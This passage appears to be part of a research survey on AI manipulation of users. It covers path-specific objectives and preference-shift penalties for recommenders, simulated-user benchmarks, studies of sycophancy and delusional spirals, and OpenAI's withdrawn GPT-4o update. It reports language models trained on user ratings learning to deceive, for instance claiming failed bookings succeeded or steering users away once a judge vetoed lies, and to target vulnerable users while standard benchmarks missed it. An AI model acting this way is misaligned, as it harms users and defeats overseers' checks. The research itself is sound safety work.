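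*Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that a common way of building the model breaks this condition. Developers often fit click models to past user data, which already reflect how people react to recommendations. Suppose the data come from a recommender that polarized its left-wing users by showing them right-wing articles. A model that takes recent history as input may learn that left-wing users click more on left-wing articles after seeing right-wing ones. It would then predict more clicks for a recommender that polarizes users, so the recommender would be rewarded for polarizing them.

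The proposal's causal diagram is the same whether or not the model has this flaw, so the diagram alone can't show that the incentive is gone. The test in *Discovering Agents* is instead whether the system would adopt a different policy if people reacted differently to its recommendations. In a simulation, a tester could change the users' reactions, collect new logs, refit the click model and retrain the recommender. If the policy changes, the recommender is adapting to its own influence on users.

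### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt extend the idea beyond clicks. They divide the state of the environment into a robust part, $S$, and a delicate part, $Z$. A part of the state is delicate if designers can't easily specify a reward for it and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example, since it may be unethical for designers to rank them. The market price of an asset is another, because a system that deliberately moved the price might be breaking the law.

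An action can earn reward through either part, just as a recommendation can earn clicks directly or by changing the user's opinions. A path-specific objective counts only the reward that doesn't pass through the delicate state. Let $\bar a$ be a default action and $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ the course that the delicate state would take after it. For each possible action $a$, the objective is the expected value of

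$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}$$

This is the total reward if the AI took action $a$ and then followed policy $\pi$, while the delicate state developed as it would have after $\bar a$. The AI's action can't affect $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$, so the AI can't raise this total by changing the delicate state.

A path-specific objective blocks more manipulation than scoring by a person's initial preferences does. Scoring by Charlie's initial preferences rewards the AI for making him anxious, because he then drinks more water. If the designers class his anxiety as delicate, a path-specific objective instead scores the AI on what he would have drunk had he stayed calm, so the AI gains nothing by making him anxious. But the objective wouldn't necessarily protect Derek, the unhappy poet. If his writing is part of the robust state, the AI still earns reward for encouraging it, with his unhappiness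 as a side effect.

Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure this quantity without further assumptions. An article changes the user's record of clicks, and that record affects later rewards both directly and through her opinions. An experimenter can't switch off only the effect on her opinions, but a simulator can. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to estimate $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$. The most principled is to simulate the person under a trusted default policy. Otherwise, designers can use a rule for how the delicate state usually develops, or hold it at its current value. The estimate must not depend on the AI's action, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

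Their first experiment is a small game in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long path earns a reward of 1 and taking the short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way on the short path, next to a river. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself but clears the path.

An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective treats the person's position as fixed, so it calculates that the short path would stay blocked even after a push. It takes the long path and earns 1. With an 11-point penalty for pushing, the ordinary agent's route would score −1 and the other agent's would still score 1. The designers could add that penalty in this game, but the method is meant for delicate states where nobody knows how large the penalty should be.

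At each step, the agent treats the person's current position as fixed. In another version, it acts at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident and then takes the short path. Its average reward rises to 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty for pushes. The agent never pushes the person in order to clear the path, but it takes no care to avoid doing so by accident.

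For this reason, safety also requires the delicate state to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed in the right places but stays shut under random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while many others try to influence them. Stability is hard to prove, though one harmful side effect can refute it.

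Their second experiment, the rerun of Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, casts doubt on the assumption. They treated readers' interests as the delicate state and loyalty as robust, reasoning that a site may earn return visits by serving readers well. Population-based training then ranked the recommenders by the clicks they would have earned if readers' interests had stayed as they were at the start, developed under random recommendations, or shifted slightly towards each reader's favourite topic at every step.

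All three versions reduced the drift in interests by the end of training, the random-recommendation version slightly more than the others. Accuracy stayed about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. But interests still drifted, because readers in this simulation come to prefer whatever they see. By design, the method did not address changes in loyalty, so a recommender could still gain by filling the site with predictable readers.

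### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

A path-specific objective needs a forecast of how the person would have developed without the AI's influence. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to learn such forecasts from a recommender's existing records, which show which items each user saw and which one they chose, but not what the user wanted.

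The researchers represent a user's preferences at step $t$ as a list of numbers, $u_t$, and the chosen item as another, $x_t$. The user's engagement is the product $u_t^\top x_t$, which is high when the item matches the preferences. They assume a known choice rule, under which users are more likely to pick more engaging items. A neural network estimates a user's next preferences from their history. The choice rule turns this estimate into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network so that these predictions match the recorded choices.

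The network can then forecast the effect of a recommender before anyone deploys it. The new recommender proposes a list of items, the network predicts the user's choice, and the program adds both to the history and repeats the process. The forecast is more reliable if the records come from many different recommenders, because the new one will create histories that the network has never seen.

To decide which changes to allow, Carroll and colleagues use two reference courses, which they call safe shifts. In one, the user keeps their initial preferences, $u_0$. In the other, the user has the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations, $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$. Ideally, the second course would describe a user who could see all the available content and choose freely, but nobody can collect data on such a user.

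The distance from a safe course is the extra engagement that the user's changed preferences produce for the same chosen items:

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[u_t^\top x_t - (u_t^{\text{safe}})^\top x_t\right]$$

Subtracting this distance from engagement, once for each reference course, has the same effect as adding engagement scores based on the safe preferences. With equal weights, the recommender maximises

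$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \left(u_t^\top x_t + u_0^\top x_t + (u_t^{\text{rnd}})^\top x_t\right)\right]$$

This only partly freezes the human. The first term still rewards engagement from the changed user, so influencing the user can increase the total objective if it raises that term by more than it lowers the other two.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences could change. Preferences were directions on a circle, and most users started near 130°. Those near 80°, and especially near 270°, chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. Users also tended to adopt preferences that suited the content they expected to see. Under random recommendations they mostly drifted towards one of these two regions, while a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove them to the other.

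The table gives the average total engagement per user, calculated with three sets of preferences. The myopic recommenders maximised only the current step's score.

| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
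| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender earned the most engagement, but users would have found its items worthless under their initial preferences. This recommender serves as the positive control. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%. The penalised recommender's high sum is weak evidence because it was trained to maximise that sum. The users' actual preferences, which stayed closer to both reference courses, are better evidence.

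In these runs the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A company would more likely train against estimated users, to avoid exposing real people to an unsafe recommender. Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders this way, then evaluated them on the simulated users. The penalised recommender scored a sum of 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. Evaluation on the estimated users ranked the two correctly but gave the unpenalised recommender 7.17, more than twice its true score. A company that relied on such estimates could pick the better recommender and still badly underestimate the harm done by the worse one.

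The training data also made the forecasts easier. In half of the 10,000 recorded sessions, the recommender matched the random recommender's even mix of content 80% of the time. The data therefore included much of the behaviour the network needed to predict. Data from a commercial platform that has always personalised its recommendations is unlikely to do so.

### Objections to freezing the objective

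Evans and Kasirzadeh object that a system using an outdated preference model serves people badly, for example by showing little political content to a user who has become interested in politics on her own.

Designers can respond by updating the frozen state. The agent in the ice-cream game uses the person's current position, and a recommender could use the user's current preferences and ignore how its next action might change them. It would then follow her new interest in politics without having an incentive to create one. But it would also accept changes it had caused by accident. If its recommendations had made her views more extreme, each update would treat those views as the new starting point.

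Using the preferences she would have developed anyway avoids this, but they are hard to estimate. Evans and Kasirzadeh credit Carroll and colleagues with progress on the problem and say that researchers need to understand much better how preferences change naturally. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) find the reasoning behind the penalty promising but criticise using random recommendations to define natural change. Random recommendations also influence people, as the drift in the news simulation shows. Carroll and colleagues present them only as an approximation that removes the recommender's control over what the user sees. They treat a large departure from the safe courses as a reason to investigate, and they accept that the penalty will sometimes apply to harmless changes.

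Ashton and Franklin's main objection is that both remedies ignore whether the user welcomes the change. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. A recommender that gradually gave him a taste for mushroom dishes would help him, yet the penalty could discourage it, and a path-specific objective would give it no credit for his new taste. They propose that recommenders learn people's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences, and ask for consent before making a recommendation that is likely to change their preferences. They concede that a recommender might then try to change the meta-preferences, so designers would have to treat those as delicate too, though Ashton and Franklin expect them to be more stable than ordinary tastes.

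Side effects are harder to deal with, because an AI that has no reason to change a person can still do so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe a user who finds radicalising content the most interesting. A recommender with a path-specific objective would show it to her because it interests her now, and the objective doesn't count the content's effect on her beliefs.

Carroll and colleagues' penalty can discourage such side effects. It lowers the recommender's score when users choose items they would have valued less under the safe courses, whether or not the recommender gained from the change. But a strong penalty based on initial preferences could lead to reward lock-in, which Carroll and colleagues say they don't want.

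A path-specific score can't reveal these side effects, because it is calculated as if the delicate state had followed its default course. To find them, a tester has to compare the simulated person's actual state with and without the AI.

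## Language models trained and tested on simulated users

To compare a simulated person's state with and without the AI, a tester needs a simulator that represents that state and lets the AI change it. Most simulated users for language-model agents instead help researchers check whether an agent can finish a task for someone who knows what they want and doesn't change their mind.

### Customers whose goal never changes

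A simulated customer is usually a language model with written instructions that describe a persona, a goal such as returning one item from an order, the facts the customer knows, and how to behave. The instructions stay the same throughout the conversation. The customer-service test τ-bench uses customers of this kind.

Customers simulated by language models tend to be too easy to deal with, because models trained as assistants cooperate even when they play the customer. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) calls this tendency "benevolence bias". As a result, an agent may look more reliable in tests than it would be with real people.

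Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, built a more difficult customer called StressSim. It has three modules. A tracker splits the goal into sub-goals and records the progress on each. A planner reads this record and the conversation, then decides what the customer should do next, including her tone and any deliberate mistake. A generator turns the plan into a message. For each task, a search procedure rewrites the planner's instructions to make the agent fail more often. It scores each conversation by

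$$R = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} S_j - \beta(1-C)$$

$S_j$ is 1 if the agent completed sub-task $j$, $C$ is 1 if the conversation is valid, and each is 0 otherwise. $\beta$ is 5, so a valid conversation scores at least −1 and an invalid one at most −5. In a valid conversation, the customer supplies all the information the agent needs, behaves naturally, stays consistent, lets the conversation progress, avoids repeating herself and keeps pursuing the assigned goal. A language model judges these criteria. Two people checked 100 of its verdicts, and their agreement with it on overall validity was 0.68 and 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

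Sharma and colleagues collected five valid conversations for each of 50 tasks per benchmark and estimated the probability that an agent would succeed at a task four times out of four. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five conversations, 0.2 if it succeeds in four, and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average scores for the retail tasks in τ-bench.

| Agent | Ordinary simulated customer | StressSim customer |
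|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.076 | 0.000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.320 | 0.000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.320 | 0.100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.296 | 0.112 |

The difficult customers often held back a detail or a request until later in the conversation. Instructions that worked against one agent didn't always work against another. Instructions found with the two smaller models had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed more often only when the search targeted it directly.

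These tests measure well whether an agent can reliably complete a task for someone who is slow, vague or awkward. The results are interpretable because the customer's goal stays constant. Otherwise, the agent might fail only because the simulated customer asked for the wrong thing, which happens often. When Nakash and colleagues had a language model check an ordinary simulator's messages on airline tasks, the model judged that about 28% missed the intent of the task.

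The same requirement can remove evidence of manipulation. Suppose a customer wants a refund, and the agent talks her out of it by falsely claiming that refunds take six months. If she gives in, the judge may decide that she has stopped pursuing her goal. If so, the testers discard the conversation and try again, up to 15 times per task. If the judge accepts the conversation, the agent fails the task because the refund is missing, but it gets the same score as an agent that pressed the wrong button.

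The planner reads the agent's messages, so those messages could change what the simulated customer does and even what she seems to want. These customers are therefore not strictly fixed models of humans. But the test counts a change of goal as a fault in the simulation, and nobody measures the customer's trust or beliefs.

Nakash and colleagues' software could help with such a measurement. It saves the conversation, the database and the random seed before each customer message, then resumes from that point with a different customer message. A tester could instead resume with a different message from the agent, such as an honest explanation in place of the false one, and compare what the customer believes and asks for afterwards.

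### Users who reward bad advice

The customer-service tests use simulated users only to measure a finished agent. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead trained language models on simulated users' ratings. They built four kinds of environment in which some or all users give high ratings to harmful replies.

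| Environment | The user's situation | What raises the rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Feels drawn to something harmful, such as gambling, drugs or violence | Encouragement | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking assistance | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip |
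| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Trying it, because the simulation makes it go well | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals a political opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The conversations were short, with one scored reply in the therapy and political environments and two in the others. The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developers had already trained it to behave safely. The same kind of model also played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10, except in action advice, where the researchers used GPT-4o-mini because Llama did not simulate users realistically enough.

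In each round of training, the current model held many conversations. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth as if users had clicked "thumbs up" and the worst-rated sixteenth as if they had clicked "thumbs down". They then trained the model on both groups with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only single answers marked good or bad rather than the pairs of answers used in RLHF. The updated model held the next round of conversations.

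Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considers taking medicine from her pharmacy to sell. The trained model calls this a temporary loan and advises her how to hide it. The same training made Gemma-2 models more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters.

All users in these first experiments gave ratings that the model could exploit, which is implausible for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into a vulnerable group and an independent group. The profiles of the vulnerable users describe them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the independent users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and continued to advise the others appropriately.

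Suppose a vulnerable user rates encouragement three points above good advice, and anyone else rates it three points below. A model then earns the highest ratings by encouraging only users who are more likely than not to be vulnerable. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the odds that a given user is vulnerable start at 1 to 49, so the model needs clues that are more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among others. A profile that describes someone as gullible can be such a clue.

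Models can also learn to target vulnerable users by a trait unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for vulnerable users and blue for the others, and the model learned to target users who liked red. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to infer which kind of user it was talking to during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

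A tester whose simulated users all reward good advice would never see this behaviour. Sampling users at random from the population in which 2% are vulnerable is not much better. A sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users, and the tester needs 149 users for a 95% chance of including at least one. Even if the sample did include one, the average over all users would look safe.

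### Safeguards and benchmarks that missed the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed public safety data into each round of training, up to 75% of the total in some runs, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and veto the harmful ones before training. This helped in several cases, though no version of the veto was best in every case.

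In booking assistance, the veto led the model to stop falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. It learned instead to steer users away from booking at all, a form of deception that was harder for the judge to detect. The judge could see the failed tool calls and had been told that hiding an error counts as deception, but it still missed many cases. In the therapy and political environments, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

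Standard benchmarks often failed to detect the change. The researchers ran the trained models on two tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. Many scores barely changed, even for models trained entirely on exploitable users. When only 2% of therapy users were vulnerable, the difference in scores from the original model disappeared. Adding safety data improved the benchmark scores without removing the behaviour, so a developer could have wrongly concluded that the model had become safer.

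The benchmarks did not detect the behaviour because their questions contained no signs of a vulnerable user. A language-model judge could detect the more obvious cases when it was given conversations with the kinds of users the tested model had trained on, but outside testers often have no access to those conversations.

When Williams and colleagues asked the model to reason before replying to a vulnerable user, it almost always justified the harmful reply by appealing to the user's well-being, and sometimes proposed deceiving the user for their own good. The researchers warn that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer, so it doesn't prove that the model intended to manipulate the user.

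### Exploiting a user without changing her

These experiments show less about lasting influence than their subject suggests. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming" because the model mostly exploits a flaw in how users give ratings. They use "tampering" only for deeper changes, such as changes to a person's preferences or values.

In therapy talk, the conversation ends once the user has rated a single reply, so the model can't gain by making her easier to please later. The rule that turns replies into ratings never changes, and the model only has to learn that some users reward encouragement. In booking assistance, the user comes to believe something false. In action advice, the model's first reply affects whether the user takes a harmful step, which affects her next rating. This case is closest to the influenceable overseer who gives higher ratings after flattery. However,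 the reply changes the user's decision and its consequences, and the simulation doesn't test for a lasting change in what she values.

The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten steps. Training became unstable, and they saw no significant increase in harm compared with conversations of one or two steps. This is weak evidence that long conversations are safe, because a better learning method might find strategies that theirs missed.

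The researchers acknowledge that some features of the environments are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and harmful actions reliably turn out well. They aimed to show that the behaviour can emerge, and a small minority of exploitable users is enough to show this. They didn't train on real people because it would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They do cite a concurrent study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), in which training on feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding answers.

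Later work has also traced flattery to the assumptions models make about users. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked language models to describe what a user probably wanted. For personal questions, such as whether the user was in the wrong in an argument, "seeking validation" was the most frequent two-word phrase in the answers. The researchers then found patterns in the models' internal activity that corresponded to such assumptions. They could change how sycophantic the replies were by strengthening or weakening these patterns.

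Cheng and colleagues also asked people what answer they would expect to the same question from an AI and from another person. People wanted objective information from the AI more often. The researchers suggest that models learn the norms of conversation between humans and don't adjust for this difference. A model could therefore flatter users without having been rewarded for changing them, so a tester who finds flattery still has to establish what caused it.

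### A rational user who becomes certain of a falsehood

Flattery can also change beliefs unintentionally. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) opens with Eugene Torres, an accountant who used a chatbot for office work and within weeks came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which people became highly confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. To study whether sycophancy can cause this, Chandra and colleagues simulate a user who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability.

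The user wonders about a claim $H$, such as whether vaccines are safe. In the simulation, the true answer is $H = 1$, and the user begins with equal confidence in $H = 1$ and $H = 0$. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each answer with the probability that she currently gives it.
2. The bot receives two pieces of evidence, each of which points to the right answer with probability 3/5 and to the wrong one with probability 2/5.
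3. The bot sends her one message about the evidence.
4. She updates her belief.

If $\rho_t$ is the message in round $t$, the update rule is

$$p_{t+1}(H) \propto p'(\rho_t \mid H)\; p_t(H)$$

Here $p'$ is the user's model of how the bot chooses messages. A naive user assumes that the bot reports a random piece of true evidence. Each message that supports the false answer therefore multiplies that answer's odds by $(3/5)/(2/5) = 3/2$, and each message that supports the true answer multiplies them by 2/3. She reaches 99% confidence in the false answer, or odds of 99 to 1, after seeing 12 more messages for it than against it, because $1.5^{12} \approx 130$ is the first power of 1.5 above 99.

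An impartial bot, which serves as the control, reports one of the two pieces of evidence at random. A sycophantic bot picks the message that best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and it may invent evidence. The parameter $\pi$ is the probability that a given message is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues also test a bot that makes random claims, to separate the effect of agreement from that of falsehood, and a sycophantic bot that can send only true evidence. The next table, calculated from their numbers, gives the chance that a message supports the false answer when the bot always uses a given strategy.

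| Bot | After the user states the false answer | After the user states the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Random claims | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sycophantic, may invent evidence | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Sycophantic, true evidence only | 0.64 | 0.16 |

With the impartial bot, misleading evidence can accumulate by chance. The probability that misleading messages ever outnumber accurate ones by 12 is $(2/3)^{12}$, or about 0.8%. This agrees with the very low rate in the simulations, which covered 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each value of $\pi$.

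When the bot was always sycophantic and could invent evidence, half of the users became at least 99% certain of the false answer. Its messages don't depend on the truth, so users are equally likely to become certain of either answer. Each time the bot agrees, the user becomes more likely to repeat the same opinion, and the bot then agrees again. If the bot's claims were purely random, about 23% of users would reach false certainty within 100 rounds. In the simulations, sycophancy raised the rate significantly above the impartial level even at $\pi = 0.1$, and at every positive $\pi$ the sycophantic bot misled naive users more often than the random one.

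Restricting the bot to true evidence reduced the rate but didn't remove the effect. When the user states the false answer, the bot can support it whenever at least one of the two pieces points that way, which happens 64% of the time. If $q$ is her confidence in the false answer, the chance that the next message supports it is

$$0.64q + 0.16(1-q) = 0.16 + 0.48q$$

When $q$ is above about 0.71, this exceeds one half, and a selection of true facts pushes her further towards the false answer on average.

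Chandra and colleagues then simulated a warned user, who knows both strategies, starts with every value of $\pi$ equally likely, and estimates $\pi$ and $H$ together. When the bot keeps agreeing with her, she gives its messages less weight. False certainty became much rarer, but when $\pi$ was between 0.1 and 0.5, it was still significantly more common with a bot that may invent evidence than with an impartial bot. Above that range, false certainty became less common because constant agreement is easy to notice. Chandra and colleagues cite measured sycophancy rates of 50% to 70% in real models.

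When users were warned and the bot used only true evidence, false certainty was still significantly more common than with an impartial bot from $\pi = 0.2$ upwards. A bot that selected true facts misled warned users more effectively than one that invented evidence, probably because selection leaves fewer signs of manipulation.

The sycophantic bot chooses each message only to support what the user has just said, and it would support the opposite opinion as readily. It has no goal for her final belief, so the change in her later beliefs is a side effect, and removing an incentive to influence them would not help. The impartial bot also influences her, usually towards the truth, whereas she would stay undecided if the bot said nothing. Chandra and colleagues' comparison with an impartial bot therefore isolates the effect of sycophancy better than a comparison with silence would.

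The paper describes the rational user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. This is doubtful, because the simulated user takes every message as new evidence and has no other source of information, while a real person may ignore the chatbot, ask a friend or read a newspaper. The model does show that even a rational user can fall into such a spiral. It does not show how often this happens to real people, or how realistic simulated belief change is in general.

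### Benchmarks with a suggestible user

Other researchers test commercial models on simulated users who are prone to delusions. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes a benchmark by the AI researcher Sam Paech that consists of 30 conversations of 20 turns each. The language model Kimi-K2 plays an open-minded, trusting and easily influenced "seeker". Depending on the scenario, the seeker pursues conspiracy theories or develops wild ideas, and the benchmark measures how readily the tested model goes along with them.

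The seeker is much more responsive than a customer with a constant goal, but the test scores the chatbot's replies, not how the seeker's beliefs change. It can show that one model encourages delusions more than another. To show that the chatbot influenced the seeker, a tester would also have to measure the seeker's beliefs during the conversation and repeat the conversation with an impartial chatbot, because a seeker told to be suggestible might develop strange beliefs with any partner.

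*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) uses a more structured design, with 16 scenarios of 12 turns each in which a delusion grows. A language-model judge scored eight models on whether they confirmed the delusion, helped with harmful plans or tried to intervene. All eight tended to support delusions more than they challenged them. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) similarly measures chatbot behaviours associated with spirals in which the person and the chatbot reinforce each other. Such scores identify risky replies but don't show how a particular person would respond, since the same reply might alarm one person and persuade another.

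Which persona a test simulates can change how models rank. *AI induced psychosis* (2025) reports that Claude 4 Sonnet did poorly on Spiral-Bench but quite well with a different set of simulated users. A good score with one persona is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to people who express their beliefs differently.

Test results can also depend on how the tester reaches the model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 both on the public chat website and through the programming interface that automated tests normally use. Kimi K2 again played the user, with 14 opening messages and 20 turns per conversation. Two people and a language model graded all 1,120 chatbot replies. Results differed between the website and the programming interface, and those from the programming interface also changed over two months. A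 pass through the programming interface may therefore not apply to the website that people use, or to the same product later in the year.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A similar problem reached real users in 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

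OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. OpenAI didn't claim that the ratings alone caused it.

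Before release, automated evaluations showed no serious problem, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were not explicitly checking for sycophancy, and none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response and later called this the wrong decision.

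The trial's users were real people whose beliefs could change, so a fixed human model can't explain the failure. The problem was that the trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use, while training had just begun to reward the same kind of ratings. If people like flattery, both the training and the trial will favour it. Separately measuring whether users had become more confident in false beliefs, for example, might have revealed a harm that their approval concealed.

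The case doesn't show that GPT-4o deliberately manipulated anyone. OpenAI's account contains no evidence that the model planned to change users and no measurements of their beliefs before and after the update. A model that had learned to give agreeable answers one at a time could have produced the same behaviour.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That weighting could penalise flattery that people later regret, but it could also reward a model for changing what satisfies them, as when the AI gained by turning Bob into a contented conspiracy theorist.

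## Whether simulated people change their minds as real people do

A test with a fixed human can't find manipulation, because its designer has ruled it out in advance. If the designer instead simulates a person whose mind can change, writes down how an AI can sway them, and a trained AI then does exactly that, the finding may also follow from the design. A sceptic could say this about the experiments by Evans and Kasirzadeh, who wrote the rule by which opposing articles polarize readers, and by Williams and colleagues, who told a language model to play users who reward harmful advice.

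### What a written-in response can show

The sceptic is right about part of the result. The designer of a simulation assumes how people respond to the AI, and can then calculate whether the objective rewards influencing them. But a finding of manipulation also depends on whether the algorithm learns the rewarded behaviour, which usually takes an experiment to establish. In Krueger and colleagues' prediction task, population-based training learned that behaviour, but ordinary gradient descent in the same environment didn't.

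The calculation is also useful in reverse. Solving the flattery example's break-even condition for $r$, the overseer's rating of honest work after flattery, shows that flattery wins over $H$ steps if

$$r > \frac{hH}{H-1}$$

With an unflattered rating of $h = 0.6$, flattery increases the total rating over four steps only if it raises later ratings above 0.8, and over ten steps only if it raises them above about 0.67. The designer can report this threshold without claiming that flattery raises real people's ratings to 0.9, and other researchers can measure whether real ratings exceed it. The designer also sets a fixed overseer's response, $r = 0.6$, and that number needs evidence as much as 0.9 does.

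A simulation can't show how often an AI would manipulate real people. The threshold for an overseer's response to flattery is the same whether one overseer in a hundred reaches it or all of them do. In one experiment, Williams and colleagues chose to make 2% of their simulated users vulnerable, so the result is not an estimate of how many real users are vulnerable.

Some simulations use a language model instead of a formula to decide how a person responds. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has 200 language models play Reddit users who discuss a topic for 50 rounds, while 80 other AI agents argue against the initial majority. Each simulated user starts with a stance and a "stance entropy", which measures how much a real user's stances varied in the past. He, Shen and colleagues treat high entropy as a sign that someone is easy to persuade.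 The share of users against capitalism ended 33.2 percentage points higher than in a run without the 80 agents, but the share against feminism ended only 0.5 points higher.

A Reddit user's stance can vary because other people persuaded them, they read something elsewhere, or they were arguing about different questions. Stance entropy doesn't separate these causes. He and colleagues checked that the simulated users' stances developed over time much as real users' had, but that doesn't show how real users would respond to 80 coordinated opponents. They present the stance shifts as a proof of concept. The simulation shows that coordinated agents can shift the stances of language models playing Reddit users, but the result extends to real users only if the models change their minds as people do.

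### Comparing people with their simulated doubles

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether simulated people change their minds as real people do after reading one set of comments. They recruited 430 people in the United Kingdom and analysed the answers of the 391 who completed the survey on time. The survey covered universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants rated their agreement with a statement from −2 to 2, read three Reddit comments, rated their agreement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. This produced 1,173 pairs of before-and-after ratings.

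Six language models then simulated each of the 391 participants. Each model received the participant's first rating, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores, along with the same three comments. It had to predict the second rating and the ranking. In the table, the average difference is the person's second rating minus the simulated one. The last column is a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

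| Model | Average difference | Average size of error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 | −0.04 |

Only Llama had a statistically significant bias in one direction after Pohl and colleagues corrected for testing six models. But the average difference can be small even when individual errors are large, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5 Mini had the smallest average difference but the second-largest errors, so it would predict a group's average opinion fairly well but an individual's opinion poorly. Testers should also compare such a simulator with a baseline that assumes each person repeats their first rating. The baseline's average error would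 equal the average distance that real people moved, so a simulator with a larger error would predict people's final opinions less accurately than assuming that nobody changes their mind.

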